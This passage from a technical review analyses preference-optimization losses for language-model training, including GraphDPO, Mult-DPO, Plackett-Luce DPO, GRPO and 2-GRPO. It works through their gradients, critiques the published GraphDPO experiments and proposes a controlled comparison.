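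$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Mult}}=-\sum_{i\ \mathrm{correct}}s_i+m\log(A+B).$$

Zhu and colleagues prove that this is an upper bound on the exact loss, with a gap of at most $(m-1)\log(1+A/B)$. The guarantee weakens as training succeeds because $A/B$ grows, so they suggest sampling harder wrong answers to keep $B$ large.

The exact loss always falls when a correct response's score rises, but the substitute can increase. The substitute's derivative with respect to a correct response's score $s_i$ is $-1+m\,e^{s_i}/(A+B)$, which turns positive once that response has more than $1/m$ of the total weight. Training then lowers the response's score because it is too far above the scores of the other correct responses.

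For language-model rollouts, the substitute may be unnecessary. With K = 8 and at least one wrong answer, the exact probability has at most 128 terms. Each term needs only a little arithmetic on eight numbers, so the calculation takes negligible compute compared with running the model. Zhu and colleagues designed the method for recommending films and books, where a user may like many items, and tested it only on that task.

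They also extend it to several levels of preference by treating each class in turn as the correct set and all lower classes as the wrong set.

### GraphDPO

GraphDPO also works with classes of tied responses, but contrasts each response separately. Let $\mathcal{N}(i)$ be the set of responses that are strictly worse than response $i$. The loss for response $i$ is

$$\ell_i=-s_i+\log\Big(e^{s_i}+\sum_{j\in\mathcal{N}(i)}e^{s_j}\Big),$$

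and the loss for the prompt is the average of $\ell_i$ over the responses that beat at least one other. Tied responses never appear in each other's sums.

On a strict ranking, $\mathcal{N}(i)$ contains every response ranked below $i$, and the terms sum to exactly the Plackett-Luce loss. A developer who ranks rollouts with a reward model and rarely sees ties would therefore, in effect, be running Plackett-Luce DPO. The two losses differ when responses tie, as in the earlier APPS problem, where two of the eight programs passed all the tests, three passed 60 per cent and three passed none.

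The graph has 21 edges, and no edges connect the seven tied pairs. When all scores are equal, a perfect program's derivative is −1 + 1/7 = −0.86, because its set has seven members (itself and the six worse programs). A 60-per-cent program has a set of four and also appears in the sets of both perfect programs, so its derivative is −1 + 1/4 + 2/7 = −0.46. A failing program appears in the sets of the two perfect programs and the three 60-per-cent programs, so its derivative is 2/7 + 3/4 = 1.04.

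| Loss at equal scores | 100% (two programs) | 60% (three) | 0% (three) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-pairs DPO on the 21 edges | −3 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| GraphDPO, summed | −0.86 | −0.46 | 1.04 |
| Mult-DPO with three levels | −0.75 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| Plackett-Luce, ties forced into an order | −0.88, −0.73 | −0.57, −0.37, −0.12 | 0.22, 0.72, 1.72 |

The overall scale of the updates matters little with an optimizer such as AdamW, so their relative sizes are more informative. GraphDPO pushes a 60-per-cent program up about half as hard as a perfect one, while all-pairs DPO pushes it up a sixth as hard. In all-pairs DPO, the upward push grows with every response beaten. In GraphDPO it levels off quickly, because beating three responses already gives 0.75 of a maximum of 1. GraphDPO therefore reinforces half-working programs more, relative to perfect ones. This could help on problems where perfect programs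 are rare, but it could also entrench partial solutions.

Forcing tied programs into an order makes the loss push nearly eight times as hard on one failing program as on another. GraphDPO avoids this, but so does all-pairs DPO when the developer leaves out tied pairs.

Liu and colleagues argue that the worst responses receive the strongest correction because they lose to the most other responses, and the table is consistent with this. But their formula for the total gradient leaves out a response's own term $\ell_i$, so it holds only for the lowest class. For the 60-per-cent programs it gives +0.29, which has the wrong sign.

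The trainer can compute the loss in time proportional to K by adding up $e^{s}$ within each class, adding the class sums from the bottom upwards, and then computing each $\ell_i$ from its own score and the running total below its class. This saves little time in practice because the arithmetic is negligible next to the model's forward passes, so Liu and colleagues used a simpler version in their experiments that takes time quadratic in K. All-pairs DPO needs the same K forward passes if the trainer groups its pairs.

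### What GraphDPO adds to the graph loss

The full training loss has two more parts. The first, *anchoring*, adds a verified solution from the dataset and ranks it above every worse rollout. This provides a training signal when all eight rollouts fail and the graph would otherwise have no edges. If all scores are equal in that case, the derivative of the loss is −0.89 with respect to the solution's score and 0.11 with respect to each failed rollout's score. If all eight rollouts succeed, the prompt still provides no training signal. Anchoring also means that the model learns from text it did not write.

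Liu and colleagues start the anchor's weight at roughly K/4 to K/3 and lower it to 1. Their formula and their published code apply this weight differently. The formula adds the weighted anchor loss to the average loss over the winning rollouts, so with five winners and a weight of 2.5, the anchor counts 12.5 times as much as one rollout. The code takes a single weighted average over the anchor and the winners, so the anchor counts 2.5 times as much. An implementation based on the formula would therefore have a much stronger anchor than the published code.

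The second part is the KL penalty, an average over rollouts of the per-token log-ratio between the trained model and the reference policy. Its value estimates a divergence, but its gradient may not do what a penalty should. Write $T(y)$ for a response's length in tokens. If the trainer holds the sampled rollouts fixed and differentiates this average, as the formula suggests, the expected gradient for fresh rollouts is

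$$\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{T(y)}=\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\frac{1}{T(y)}\right].$$

The reference policy no longer appears in this term, which on average only encourages longer responses. A real penalty requires putting the log-ratio into the reward or using a different estimator.

### Correct against wrong

With a pass-or-fail verifier, all these losses have the same initial gradient direction with respect to the scores. Suppose $m$ rollouts are correct and $n$ are wrong. When all scores are equal, a loss that ignores order within each class must have the same derivative, $-a$, for every correct response and the same derivative, $b$, for every wrong one. The derivatives sum to zero, so $ma=nb$ and $a/b=n/m$. With three correct responses and five wrong ones, a gradient step on the scores raises each correct score by five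 units for every three it lowers each wrong one.

The same holds for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that many developers use to train reasoning models. GRPO samples a group of responses, and gives each one an *advantage*, its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. It then raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers that of the others. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean is $m/K$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{mn}/K$, so the advantages are

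$$A^{+}=\sqrt{n/m},\qquad A^{-}=-\sqrt{m/n}.$$

Their ratio is again $n$ to $m$ in size. Li, Lan and Qi (2026), in *When Right Meets Wrong*, rewrite the GRPO objective as a sum over all pairs of a correct and a wrong response. Let $\rho$ be a response's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. Leaving aside the limits that GRPO places on this ratio, the objective for one prompt is

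$$\sum_{i\ \mathrm{correct}}\;\sum_{j\ \mathrm{wrong}}\frac{1}{K\sqrt{mn}}\,(\rho_i-\rho_j).$$

GRPO therefore makes the same comparisons as all-pairs DPO without ties. The ratio is exact when the loss treats each response as a whole, as it does here. The usual token-level objective divides each response's contribution by its length, so a long wrong answer is penalized less than a short one.

Within each prompt, the first step has the same direction under every loss, so it can differ only in scale, which sets how much weight each prompt gets. The table gives the total upward push on the correct responses for K = 8, omitting the factor β from the score-based losses.

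| Loss | Formula | 1 correct | 4 correct | 7 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, summed | mn/2 | 3.5 | 8 | 3.5 |
| All pairs, averaged | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mult-DPO | mn/K | 0.88 | 2 | 0.88 |
| GraphDPO | n/(n+1) | 0.88 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| GRPO | √(mn)/K | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

GraphDPO is the only one of the five that treats hard and easy problems differently. A problem that the model solved once in eight attempts gets 1.75 times the weight of a problem that it solved seven times. A developer could get the same weighting in all-pairs DPO by multiplying each prompt's average loss by $2n/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of incorrect responses.

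After the first steps, the losses also divide the gradient differently among the responses to a prompt. Suppose one of three correct answers has a score of 3, while the other two and all five wrong answers are still at 0.

| Loss | Leading correct answer | Each other correct answer | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, summed | −0.24 | −2.5 | 1.05 |
| Unweighted set contrast | −0.17 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
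| Mult-DPO | 1.22 | −0.89 | 0.11 |
| GraphDPO, summed | −0.2 | −0.83 | 0.37 |
| GRPO (advantage, sign reversed) | −1.29 | −1.29 | 0.77 |

When one correct answer is ahead of the others, all-pairs DPO and GraphDPO both concentrate their updates on the correct answers that still lag. The set contrast produces almost no update, and Mult-DPO lowers the leading correct answer's score. GRPO does not use the reference-based score in its advantages, so it keeps raising the leading answer's probability as strongly as before until the probability ratio reaches its limit. It then samples a new group, and it stops updating on the prompt only when all the new responses have the same reward.

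### Whether GRPO and DPO are the same method

The shared starting direction has led to two seemingly contradictory claims. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (Truong, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) argues that DPO has the same pairwise optimization direction as GRPO and needs less computation. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) argues that DPO and GRPO are fundamentally different.

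GRPO fails Gaikwad's test, which requires a method to give every pair of responses to a prompt the same weight, whatever else is in the group. The formula above gives a pair the weight $1/(K\sqrt{mn})$, which is 0.047 in a group of eight with one correct answer and 0.031 in one with four correct answers. The same two responses count 51 per cent more in the first group, and redefining the scores cannot remove the difference.

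Both claims can hold. The directions agree for one prompt at equal scores, but a training step sums over many prompts, so different prompt weights change the total. The weights within a prompt then start to differ as well.

The failed test is only limited evidence of a difference between pairwise and group losses. Averaging all-pairs DPO within each prompt also makes a pair's weight depend on the group, since each pair then counts $1/(mn)$, and so does the softmax in GraphDPO. Gaikwad's notion of equivalence is also coarse, because it depends only on which responses a method ultimately prefers. His classification puts DPO with label smoothing in the same class as plain DPO, although only the smoothed version has a finite target margin.

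Unlike DPO and the ranking losses, GRPO uses the size of the reward, so a program that passes 60 per cent of the tests gets a different advantage from one that passes 90, even if each ranks second in its group. GRPO also needs responses from a recent version of the model. DPO and the ranking losses can train on stored responses from any source, though Liu and colleagues also sampled fresh ones when they ran GraphDPO.

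### Errors in the ranking

All the ranking losses take the grader's order as given. Wu and colleagues modify the Plackett-Luce loss to allow for mistakes. They assume that an adversary can move a share ρ of the probability from the observed ranking to any others, and they minimize the loss under the worst such change:

$$(1-\rho)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PL}}(\text{observed ranking})+\rho\,\max_{\text{rankings}}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PL}}.$$

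Sorting the responses by score finds the maximum over all K! rankings. The loss subtracts the same total score for every ranking, so only the logarithms of the sums over the remaining responses matter. These sums are largest when the lowest-scoring responses are removed first, so the worst ranking is the reverse of the model's own ranking.

For K = 2, the result is a selective form of label smoothing. If the model already orders the pair correctly, the loss treats the label as wrong with probability ρ. This also limits the growth of the margin by giving it a finite target of $\log((1-\rho)/\rho)$, or 2.94 for ρ = 0.05. If the model orders the pair wrongly, the observed ranking is already the worst case, so the ordinary DPO loss applies.

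Wu and colleagues tested the loss on UltraFeedback's groups of four responses by corrupting the training rankings in two ways. One swaps the two neighbours with the closest grades, and the other moves a lower-ranked response to first place. They measured Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that a model orders the same way as clean rankings minus the share it orders the opposite way. These are the results for Qwen3-8B.

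| Training rankings | DPO | Plackett-Luce | Robust, ρ = 0.05 | Robust, ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| Near-ties swapped in all | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| Wrong first place in 40% | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| Wrong first place in all | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

False winners do far more damage than swapped neighbours. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the first Plackett-Luce choice, which involves every response, but DPO has no such choice and suffers as well. The size of the error also matters, because moving the last of four responses to the top reverses three of the six pairs, while swapping neighbours reverses one.

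The correction's benefit is modest and depends on ρ. With ρ at 0.05, it does slightly worse than the plain loss on clean data and better on all three corrupted sets, but at 0.10 it does worse on every set. A developer who does not know the error rate could easily pick a value that makes results worse.

Liu and colleagues propose a different treatment for GraphDPO, giving uncertain comparisons edge weights between 0 and 1, but they did not test it. They claim that the softmax makes GraphDPO robust to noise because low-scoring responses get exponentially little weight. This protects against some errors, but not against a verifier that rejects a correct answer. The model probably scores such an answer highly, so the softmax puts most of the downward push on it.

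### Several graders at once

When graders or criteria disagree, a single ranking has to hide the disagreement. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing*, replace the ranking with a target share $q_i$ for each response and train the softmax of the scores to match it:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_i q_i\log P_i,\qquad P_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial s_i}=P_i-q_i.$$

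Each criterion, such as helpfulness or honesty, has its own target, and $q$ is a weighted average of these targets. If every target share is positive, the loss has a finite solution, where the margin between two responses is the logarithm of the ratio of their shares. With shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the margin between the best and worst responses is $\ln(0.4/0.1) \approx 1.39$. The drawback is that someone has to choose the shares, and a ranking alone does not determine them.

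When criteria rank responses differently, the choice of loss affects how compromise answers score. Suppose one criterion ranks three responses A, B, C and another, equally important, ranks them C, B, A. All-pairs DPO gives all three the same score, because every pair splits evenly. Plackett-Luce DPO scores B 0.35 above the others, because B never comes last. If each criterion instead assigns shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to its first, second and third choices, the average shares are 0.4 for A and C and 0.2 for B, and training on them puts B 0.69 below the others. That would be the wrong result for a developer who wants answers that are acceptable on every criterion.

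Sun and colleagues vary the criterion weights during training and say that a user can then adjust the trade-off between criteria without retraining. The loss as written does not support this, because the model never receives the weights. The loss is linear in the target, so if the weights are drawn independently of the prompt, the expected loss is the same as if training had used their average throughout. To offer users this choice, a developer would have to include the weights in the prompt or train a separate model for each setting.

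## Experiments that compare pairs with groups

Liu and colleagues found that GraphDPO beat DPO by about five points on each of their three benchmarks. But they trained DPO on one pair per prompt, so their results do not compare a group loss with training on all the pairs, which is the practice they criticize. Other results in the paper suggest that part of the gain comes from how each method handles ties. A separate study of GRPO found that groups of two rollouts do nearly as well as groups of 16.

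### The GraphDPO results

Liu and colleagues trained two four-billion-parameter models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers, on 7,473 GSM8K problems and, in separate runs, on 1,000 MATH problems. Qwen3-4B-Instruct trained on 1,644 APPS problems. Every preference-based method used K = 8 rollouts per prompt and the same optimizer. The test sets were 1,319 GSM8K problems, the 500 MATH problems in MATH-500, and 1,000 APPS problems, with APPS scored by the pass rate on hidden tests.

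The table gives scores in per cent, with the standard deviation between runs where there was more than one.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80.89 | 32.80 | 44.22 |
| Fine-tuning on reference solutions | 84.15 | 54.80 | 59.08 |
| GRPO | 85.59 ± 0.30 | 84.00 ± 0.28 | 68.67 ± 1.18 |
| DPO, best versus worst | 87.05 ± 0.78 | 82.70 ± 0.42 | 68.35 ± 1.06 |
| SPIN | 88.10 ± 0.86 | 79.80 ± 0.57 | 65.20 ± 1.13 |
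| PRO | 88.82 ± 0.16 | 82.30 ± 1.84 | 68.84 ± 0.37 |
| LiPO | 89.65 ± 0.59 | 85.40 ± 0.28 | 68.96 ± 0.51 |
| MPO | 89.98 ± 0.35 | 84.50 ± 0.42 | 67.72 ± 0.73 |
| SWEPO | 91.29 ± 0.11 | 85.00 ± 0.85 | 67.38 ± 1.44 |
| GraphDPO | 92.42 ± 0.33 | 87.40 ± 0.20 | 72.93 ± 0.72 |
| GraphDPO with anchoring | 92.75 ± 0.09 | 88.87 ± 0.61 | 73.76 ± 0.19 |

SPIN is a self-play method that trains on pairs of responses over repeated rounds. PRO applies a Plackett-Luce loss to a strict ranking of responses, and SWEPO uses a weighted contrast between groups of responses. The previous section described LiPO, MPO and GRPO.

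The anchored version of GraphDPO learns from reference solutions as well as its own attempts, so the version without anchoring is the fairer comparison with methods that learn only from rollouts. Liu and colleagues mostly quote the anchored margins. They report that GraphDPO leads its strongest rival by 3.47 points on MATH-500 and 4.80 on APPS, but these leads shrink to 2.00 and 3.97 without anchoring. They describe its lead over SWEPO on GSM8K as roughly 14 times the pooled standard deviation, which falls to about 4.6 times without anchoring.

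These leads are still sizeable, and GraphDPO came first on every benchmark. The lead on MATH-500 is the least certain, because two points there amount to ten problems. If GraphDPO and LiPO disagreed on a tenth of the problems, the difference would have a standard error of about 1.4 points from the choice of test problems alone.

Using the whole group did not reliably help the other methods. PRO beat DPO by 1.77 points on GSM8K, lost by 0.40 on MATH-500 and won by 0.49 on APPS. LiPO beat DPO on all three, by 2.60, 2.70 and 0.61 points respectively. On APPS, MPO and SWEPO both scored below DPO, although DPO used only two of the eight rollouts.

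### What the DPO baseline leaves out

The DPO runs used the top and bottom responses from each group of eight. The table does not include all-pairs DPO, so the experiments cannot show that redundant or conflicting pairs did harm.

On GSM8K and MATH, best-versus-worst selection picks one correct and one wrong response, because the verifier gives only two grades. If the choice within each grade is random and all scores are equal, the expected gradient is the same as the average over all correct-wrong pairs, but a single pair gives a noisier estimate. With four correct and four wrong rollouts, averaging over all 16 pairs would cut the variance due to this choice to a quarter. GraphDPO also uses all eight rollouts, so some of its lead over DPO may come from reduced noise, which all-pairs DPO would also provide.

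GraphDPO finished 6.83 points higher than GRPO on GSM8K, even though both methods start by pushing the responses to a prompt in the same direction on right-or-wrong problems. The gap could arise because the methods weight prompts differently and diverge as training proceeds. But a gap that large could also reflect settings that suited one method better than the other, and Liu and colleagues do not report a separate search for the best settings of each baseline.

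### How much of the gain comes from ties

Responses on GSM8K and MATH receive one of only two grades, so their preference graphs have two layers and no chains in which A beats B and B beats C. Transitivity therefore cannot explain GraphDPO's results on these benchmarks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and credit the gain to leaving out ties and to the loss normalizing each response against the worse ones.

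They also varied the number of rollouts on GSM8K, training PRO and GraphDPO through the same software.

| K | PRO | GraphDPO | GraphDPO with anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86.7 | 88.78 | 91.81 |
| 4 | 88.3 | 92.04 | 92.12 |
| 8 | 88.7 | 92.42 | 92.75 |

At K = 2, the graph has at most one edge, and the PRO and GraphDPO losses both reduce to the DPO loss on a single pair. They differ in how they handle ties, since PRO forces tied responses into an order and GraphDPO skips them. GraphDPO still leads PRO by 2.08 points, more than half of its 3.72-point lead at K = 8.

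Ties are very common in this setting. The starting model answers 81 per cent of GSM8K test problems correctly. If it does about as well on the training problems, at least 69 per cent of two-rollout groups are tied at the start of training, and the share grows as the model improves. Most of PRO's updates at K = 2 therefore train on made-up preferences. Leaving out these preferences is a good idea, but any pairwise trainer can do it.

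The K = 2 run also beat the DPO baseline, which chose its pair from eight rollouts and scored 87.05. Both runs used the same loss on one pair per prompt, so the 1.73-point difference must come from something other than the graph. Possible causes include GraphDPO's KL penalty, the treatment of groups with eight equal grades, and chance.

Some evidence suggests that ties are not the whole explanation. GraphDPO beat MPO by 2.44 points on GSM8K, even though MPO contrasts sets without ordering their members. GraphDPO also beat LiPO by 2.77 points. LiPO's standard weights drop tied pairs too, though the version that Liu and colleagues ran may have ranked tied responses anyway. The remaining gap could come from normalizing each response separately or from better-suited settings.

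The increase from K = 2 to K = 8 is hard to attribute to richer graphs. The batch size stayed at 32 prompts, so a larger K also meant more rollouts and more prompts with both a correct and a wrong answer to compare. At the starting model's accuracy, at most 31 per cent of prompts would have both at K = 2, 57 per cent at K = 4 and 82 per cent at K = 8. That is at most about 10 prompts per batch at K = 2 and 26 at K = 8.

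Anchoring fits the same pattern. It added 3.03 points at K = 2, where many groups contain no correct answer or no contrast, but only 0.33 at K = 8. Adding the reference solution to PRO at K = 8 did not help (88.3 with it, 88.7 without). Liu and colleagues say these comparisons between PRO and GraphDPO use a single seed, although the GraphDPO score at K = 8 is identical to the multi-seed average in the main results. A difference of a few tenths of a point could easily be noise.

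### Whether deeper rankings help

APPS is the only one of the three benchmarks that can test the value of a ranking with several levels. The tests for each problem form up to ten groups, which allows up to 11 different pass rates. In practice, the rollouts reached at least three different pass rates on only 17.8 per cent of the sampled problems.

Liu and colleagues report that GraphDPO's improvement over the starting model rose with the number of levels, from 16.8 points at two levels to 25.9 at three and 36.2 at four or more. They attribute the rise to the multi-layer graph. But any method might improve most over the starting model on problems that model can partly solve. Crediting the graph would require showing that GraphDPO's lead over DPO or LiPO also grows with the number of levels on the same problems.

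The counts are also inconsistent. The results by depth put 329 problems in the two-level group, 58 in the three-level group and 13 in the deepest group, for a total of 400. But according to the text, only 47 per cent of the problems, or 188, had at least two levels. About 212 of the 329 must therefore have had one level, meaning that all eight programs passed the same share of tests. If all eight passed every test, there was no room to improve, and if all eight failed, the problem may have been too hard. Including these problems probably lowers the two-level average and makes the trend look steeper.

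The depth results also do not match GraphDPO's overall gain on APPS. Weighted by the number of problems, the three improvements average 18.75 points, but the overall gain is 28.71 points without anchoring and more with it. A different sampling method or set of problems might explain the gap.

GraphDPO's leads across the three benchmarks give mixed support to the idea that depth matters.

| GraphDPO's lead, without anchoring | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
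|---|---|---|---|
| Over DPO | 5.37 | 4.70 | 4.58 |
| Over PRO | 3.60 | 5.10 | 4.09 |
| Over the strongest rival | 1.13 | 2.00 | 3.97 |

Liu and colleagues point out that the method's lead over the strongest rival is largest on APPS. Its lead over DPO, however, is smallest there. The method also beats DPO by about five points where the graph has no depth, and whatever causes that gain could also contribute to the gain on APPS.

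### Differences between seeds

The methods with the largest spread between runs differed by benchmark, so these results do not show that pairwise training is less stable. DPO and SPIN had the largest spreads on GSM8K, but PRO had the largest on MATH-500, at 1.84 points compared with 0.42 for DPO. On APPS, SWEPO and GRPO varied more than DPO.

These spreads are also very rough estimates. Liu and colleagues say they used multiple seeds but don't say how many. The number can be estimated from the MATH-500 scores, because one run on 500 problems always scores a multiple of 0.2. The averages and spreads of all seven baselines fit exactly two runs. For example, scores of 81.0 and 83.6 would give PRO's average and spread. The two GraphDPO entries fit three runs. If PRO and DPO were equally variable, two runs of each would still produce spreads this unequal about 29 per cent of the time.

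### Other limits of the experiments

The starting model's score of 32.80 per cent on MATH-500 is low for a model built for reasoning. Liu and colleagues limited its responses to 2,000 tokens on MATH and 1,024 on GSM8K, and many of its failures may be responses that were cut off before reaching an answer. If so, much of the 50-point improvement under DPO came from learning to finish within the limit. A model might learn to do that faster with a group loss than with a pairwise loss, even if the group loss is no better for learning mathematics.

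Liu and colleagues list several limitations of their work. All the experiments used Qwen3 models with four billion parameters, and all the graphs consisted of ordered levels built from verifier grades. They did not test noisy human preferences or partial orders that do not form levels. GraphDPO depends on the quality of the rollouts and may amplify biases in the preferences. They put the reference solutions used for anchoring into the model's own reasoning format, which may make anchoring look more useful than it would be with less familiar text. Because they used a filtered version of APPS, their scores on it are not comparable with those in earlier work.

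### Two rollouts against sixteen

Researchers have also studied whether GRPO needs large groups. The usual argument for them is that they give a more accurate estimate of the average reward, and so of how much better or worse each response is. In *It Takes Two*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue that the contrast between correct and wrong responses matters more than this accuracy. Their method, 2-GRPO, uses only two rollouts, which is enough for a contrast.

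Their argument rests on a standard way of reducing noise. Let $g^{+}$ and $g^{-}$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of a correct and a wrong response. Both responses come from the same model and prompt, so these gradients tend to be positively correlated, and subtracting one from the other cancels some of the noise they share. With a correlation of $\rho$ and the best choice of coefficient $c$,

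$$\mathrm{Var}(g^{+}-c\,g^{-})=(1-\rho^{2})\,\mathrm{Var}(g^{+}).$$

A correlation of 0.8 would leave 36 per cent of the variance. Similar gradients can also be a disadvantage in DPO, because they can cause likelihood displacement.

With two rollouts and right-or-wrong rewards, the advantages are +1 and −1 if one answer is right and the other wrong, and zero otherwise. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the average push towards correct answers is proportional to $p(1-p)$ for groups of two and approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for very large groups. Under 2-GRPO, a problem the model solves 10 per cent of the time therefore gets 36 per cent of the weight of one it solves half the time, compared with 60 per cent in a large group. Reducing the group size thus changes the relative weight of problems as well as the noise.

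Wu, Ma and colleagues trained three models for ten epochs with groups of 2 and groups of 16. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over 32 samples per problem and then over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model and training data | Before training | 2 rollouts | 16 rollouts | Hours, 2 against 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 18.1 | 33.4 | 34.3 | 2.1 / 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 21.3 | 40.4 | 39.9 | 2.4 / 9.3 |
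| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, MATH | 33.3 | 42.2 | 43.8 | 7.1 / 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DAPO-Math sample | 18.1 | 33.9 | 35.9 | 2.1 / 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-Math sample | 21.3 | 41.7 | 42.9 | 3.6 / 17.7 |

They report that 2-GRPO kept 98.1 per cent of the performance of 16-GRPO with 12.5 per cent of the rollouts and 21 per cent of the training time. The 98.1 per cent figure includes performance the models already had before training. 2-GRPO kept about 94 per cent of 16-GRPO's improvement in average accuracy across these five comparisons. This is still a very good result with an eighth of the rollouts, but 16-GRPO did better in four of the five comparisons.

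Some individual losses were larger. The DeepSeek model solved 46.8 per cent of AIME 2025 problems at least once in 32 attempts when trained with two rollouts per prompt, and 56.4 per cent when trained with 16. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so this is a difference of about three. The published results also don't show how much scores varied between random seeds.

The two arms also differed in prompts per batch and learning rate. Each batch contained 512 rollouts, from either 256 prompts with two rollouts each or 32 prompts with 16 each. With more prompts per batch, 2-GRPO made fewer updates per epoch, so Wu, Ma and colleagues raised its learning rate eightfold. The extra prompts may explain why two rollouts did relatively well here but poorly in the GraphDPO experiment, where the number of prompts per batch stayed at 32. Adding prompts makes up for the many groups that turn out to be tied.

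### Hard problems and larger groups

Sampling two rollouts per prompt works poorly for problems the model rarely solves. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it mainly for problems with a pass rate between 30 and 70 per cent, and warns that below 10 per cent both rollouts often fail. At a 10 per cent pass rate, a pair contains one success and one failure only 18 per cent of the time, while a group of 16 contains at least one of each 81 per cent of the time.

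Wu, Ma and colleagues answer this concern by comparing equal numbers of rollouts. At the same pass rate, eight separate pairs spread over training have an 80 per cent chance of including at least one mixed pair, nearly as high as the chance of a mixed result from one group of 16. This chance rises if the model improves between pairs.

That argument is sound, but their main experiment did not use equal numbers of rollouts. Over ten epochs, each problem received 20 rollouts under 2-GRPO and 160 under 16-GRPO. If a problem had a constant 2 per cent pass rate, the chance of sampling at least one correct answer would be 33 per cent under 2-GRPO and 96 per cent under 16-GRPO. A developer who cares about the hardest problems should therefore use some of the compute saved by 2-GRPO for more attempts.

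They also tested a version that samples again whenever both rollouts get the same reward. In a longer run on MATH, this version did better than 16-GRPO in less time. Their analysis covers only right-or-wrong rewards, so it does not address rankings with several levels. They leave continuous rewards to future work.

Larger groups helped more in other experiments. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) compared groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 on models with seven billion parameters. For the same number of distinct training samples, groups of 32 gave the lowest test loss. With compute held constant, small groups did better at low compute budgets and large groups at high ones. This is compatible with the results for 2-GRPO, which had a small rollout budget.

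*CLIPO* (2026), which adds a contrastive learning term to group-based reinforcement learning, also found that performance generally rose with group size and was best at 32. In *Search-E1* (2026), a study of models that search for information while reasoning, reducing the group from five rollouts to three lowered the score by 0.9 points. The paper attributes the drop to the fact that three rollouts often all succeed or all fail.

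Together, these experiments suggest that more rollouts help mainly by providing more contrasts and less noise. They don't show which loss makes the best use of a given set of rollouts, because they vary how many rollouts the model learns from.

### The missing comparison

Two experiments described earlier come closer to comparing losses on the same groups, but neither settles the question. Wu, Qian and colleagues measured how well models rank existing responses, but a model can get better at ranking without writing better responses. Zhao and colleagues measured the quality of new answers, but their data had few of the ties that verifiers produce.

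A direct test of the criticism in *Beyond Pairs* would train all-pairs DPO and GraphDPO on the same rollouts. Both methods should omit ties and keep all of a prompt's pairs in one update. The all-pairs loss should be averaged over each prompt's pairs. Both methods should use the same KL penalty and number of prompts per batch, but β and the learning rate should be tuned separately for each method, with equal search budgets.

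The simplest version would sample eight rollouts per problem once, store them and train every method on them. A second version would sample new rollouts during training, as GraphDPO normally does. Each method would soon be training on different data, so the result would reflect the whole training process rather than the loss alone.

The test should use problems graded on several levels, because on right-or-wrong problems the two losses initially differ only in how they weight prompts. Selecting problems whose rollouts reach at least three levels would make any effect of depth easier to detect.

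Three further runs would help identify the cause of any difference:

- Best-versus-worst DPO without ties would show how much the unused rollouts matter.
- All-pairs DPO with ties forced into an order would measure the harm from made-up preferences.
- GraphDPO with edges only between neighbouring levels would test transitivity directly, because it removes the comparisons that the others imply.

If the standard deviation between seeds is about one point, as it was for DPO on APPS, detecting a two-point difference with 80 per cent probability takes about five runs of each method. Detecting a one-point difference takes about 17. Experiments should report the difference between the two losses at each depth, along with margins, the log-probability of the best response and the variation in gradients. If the group loss is better because of transitivity, GraphDPO's lead over all-pairs DPO should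 grow with the number of levels. If the lead disappears once both methods leave out ties and use every rollout, pairwise training was not the reason DPO trailed.
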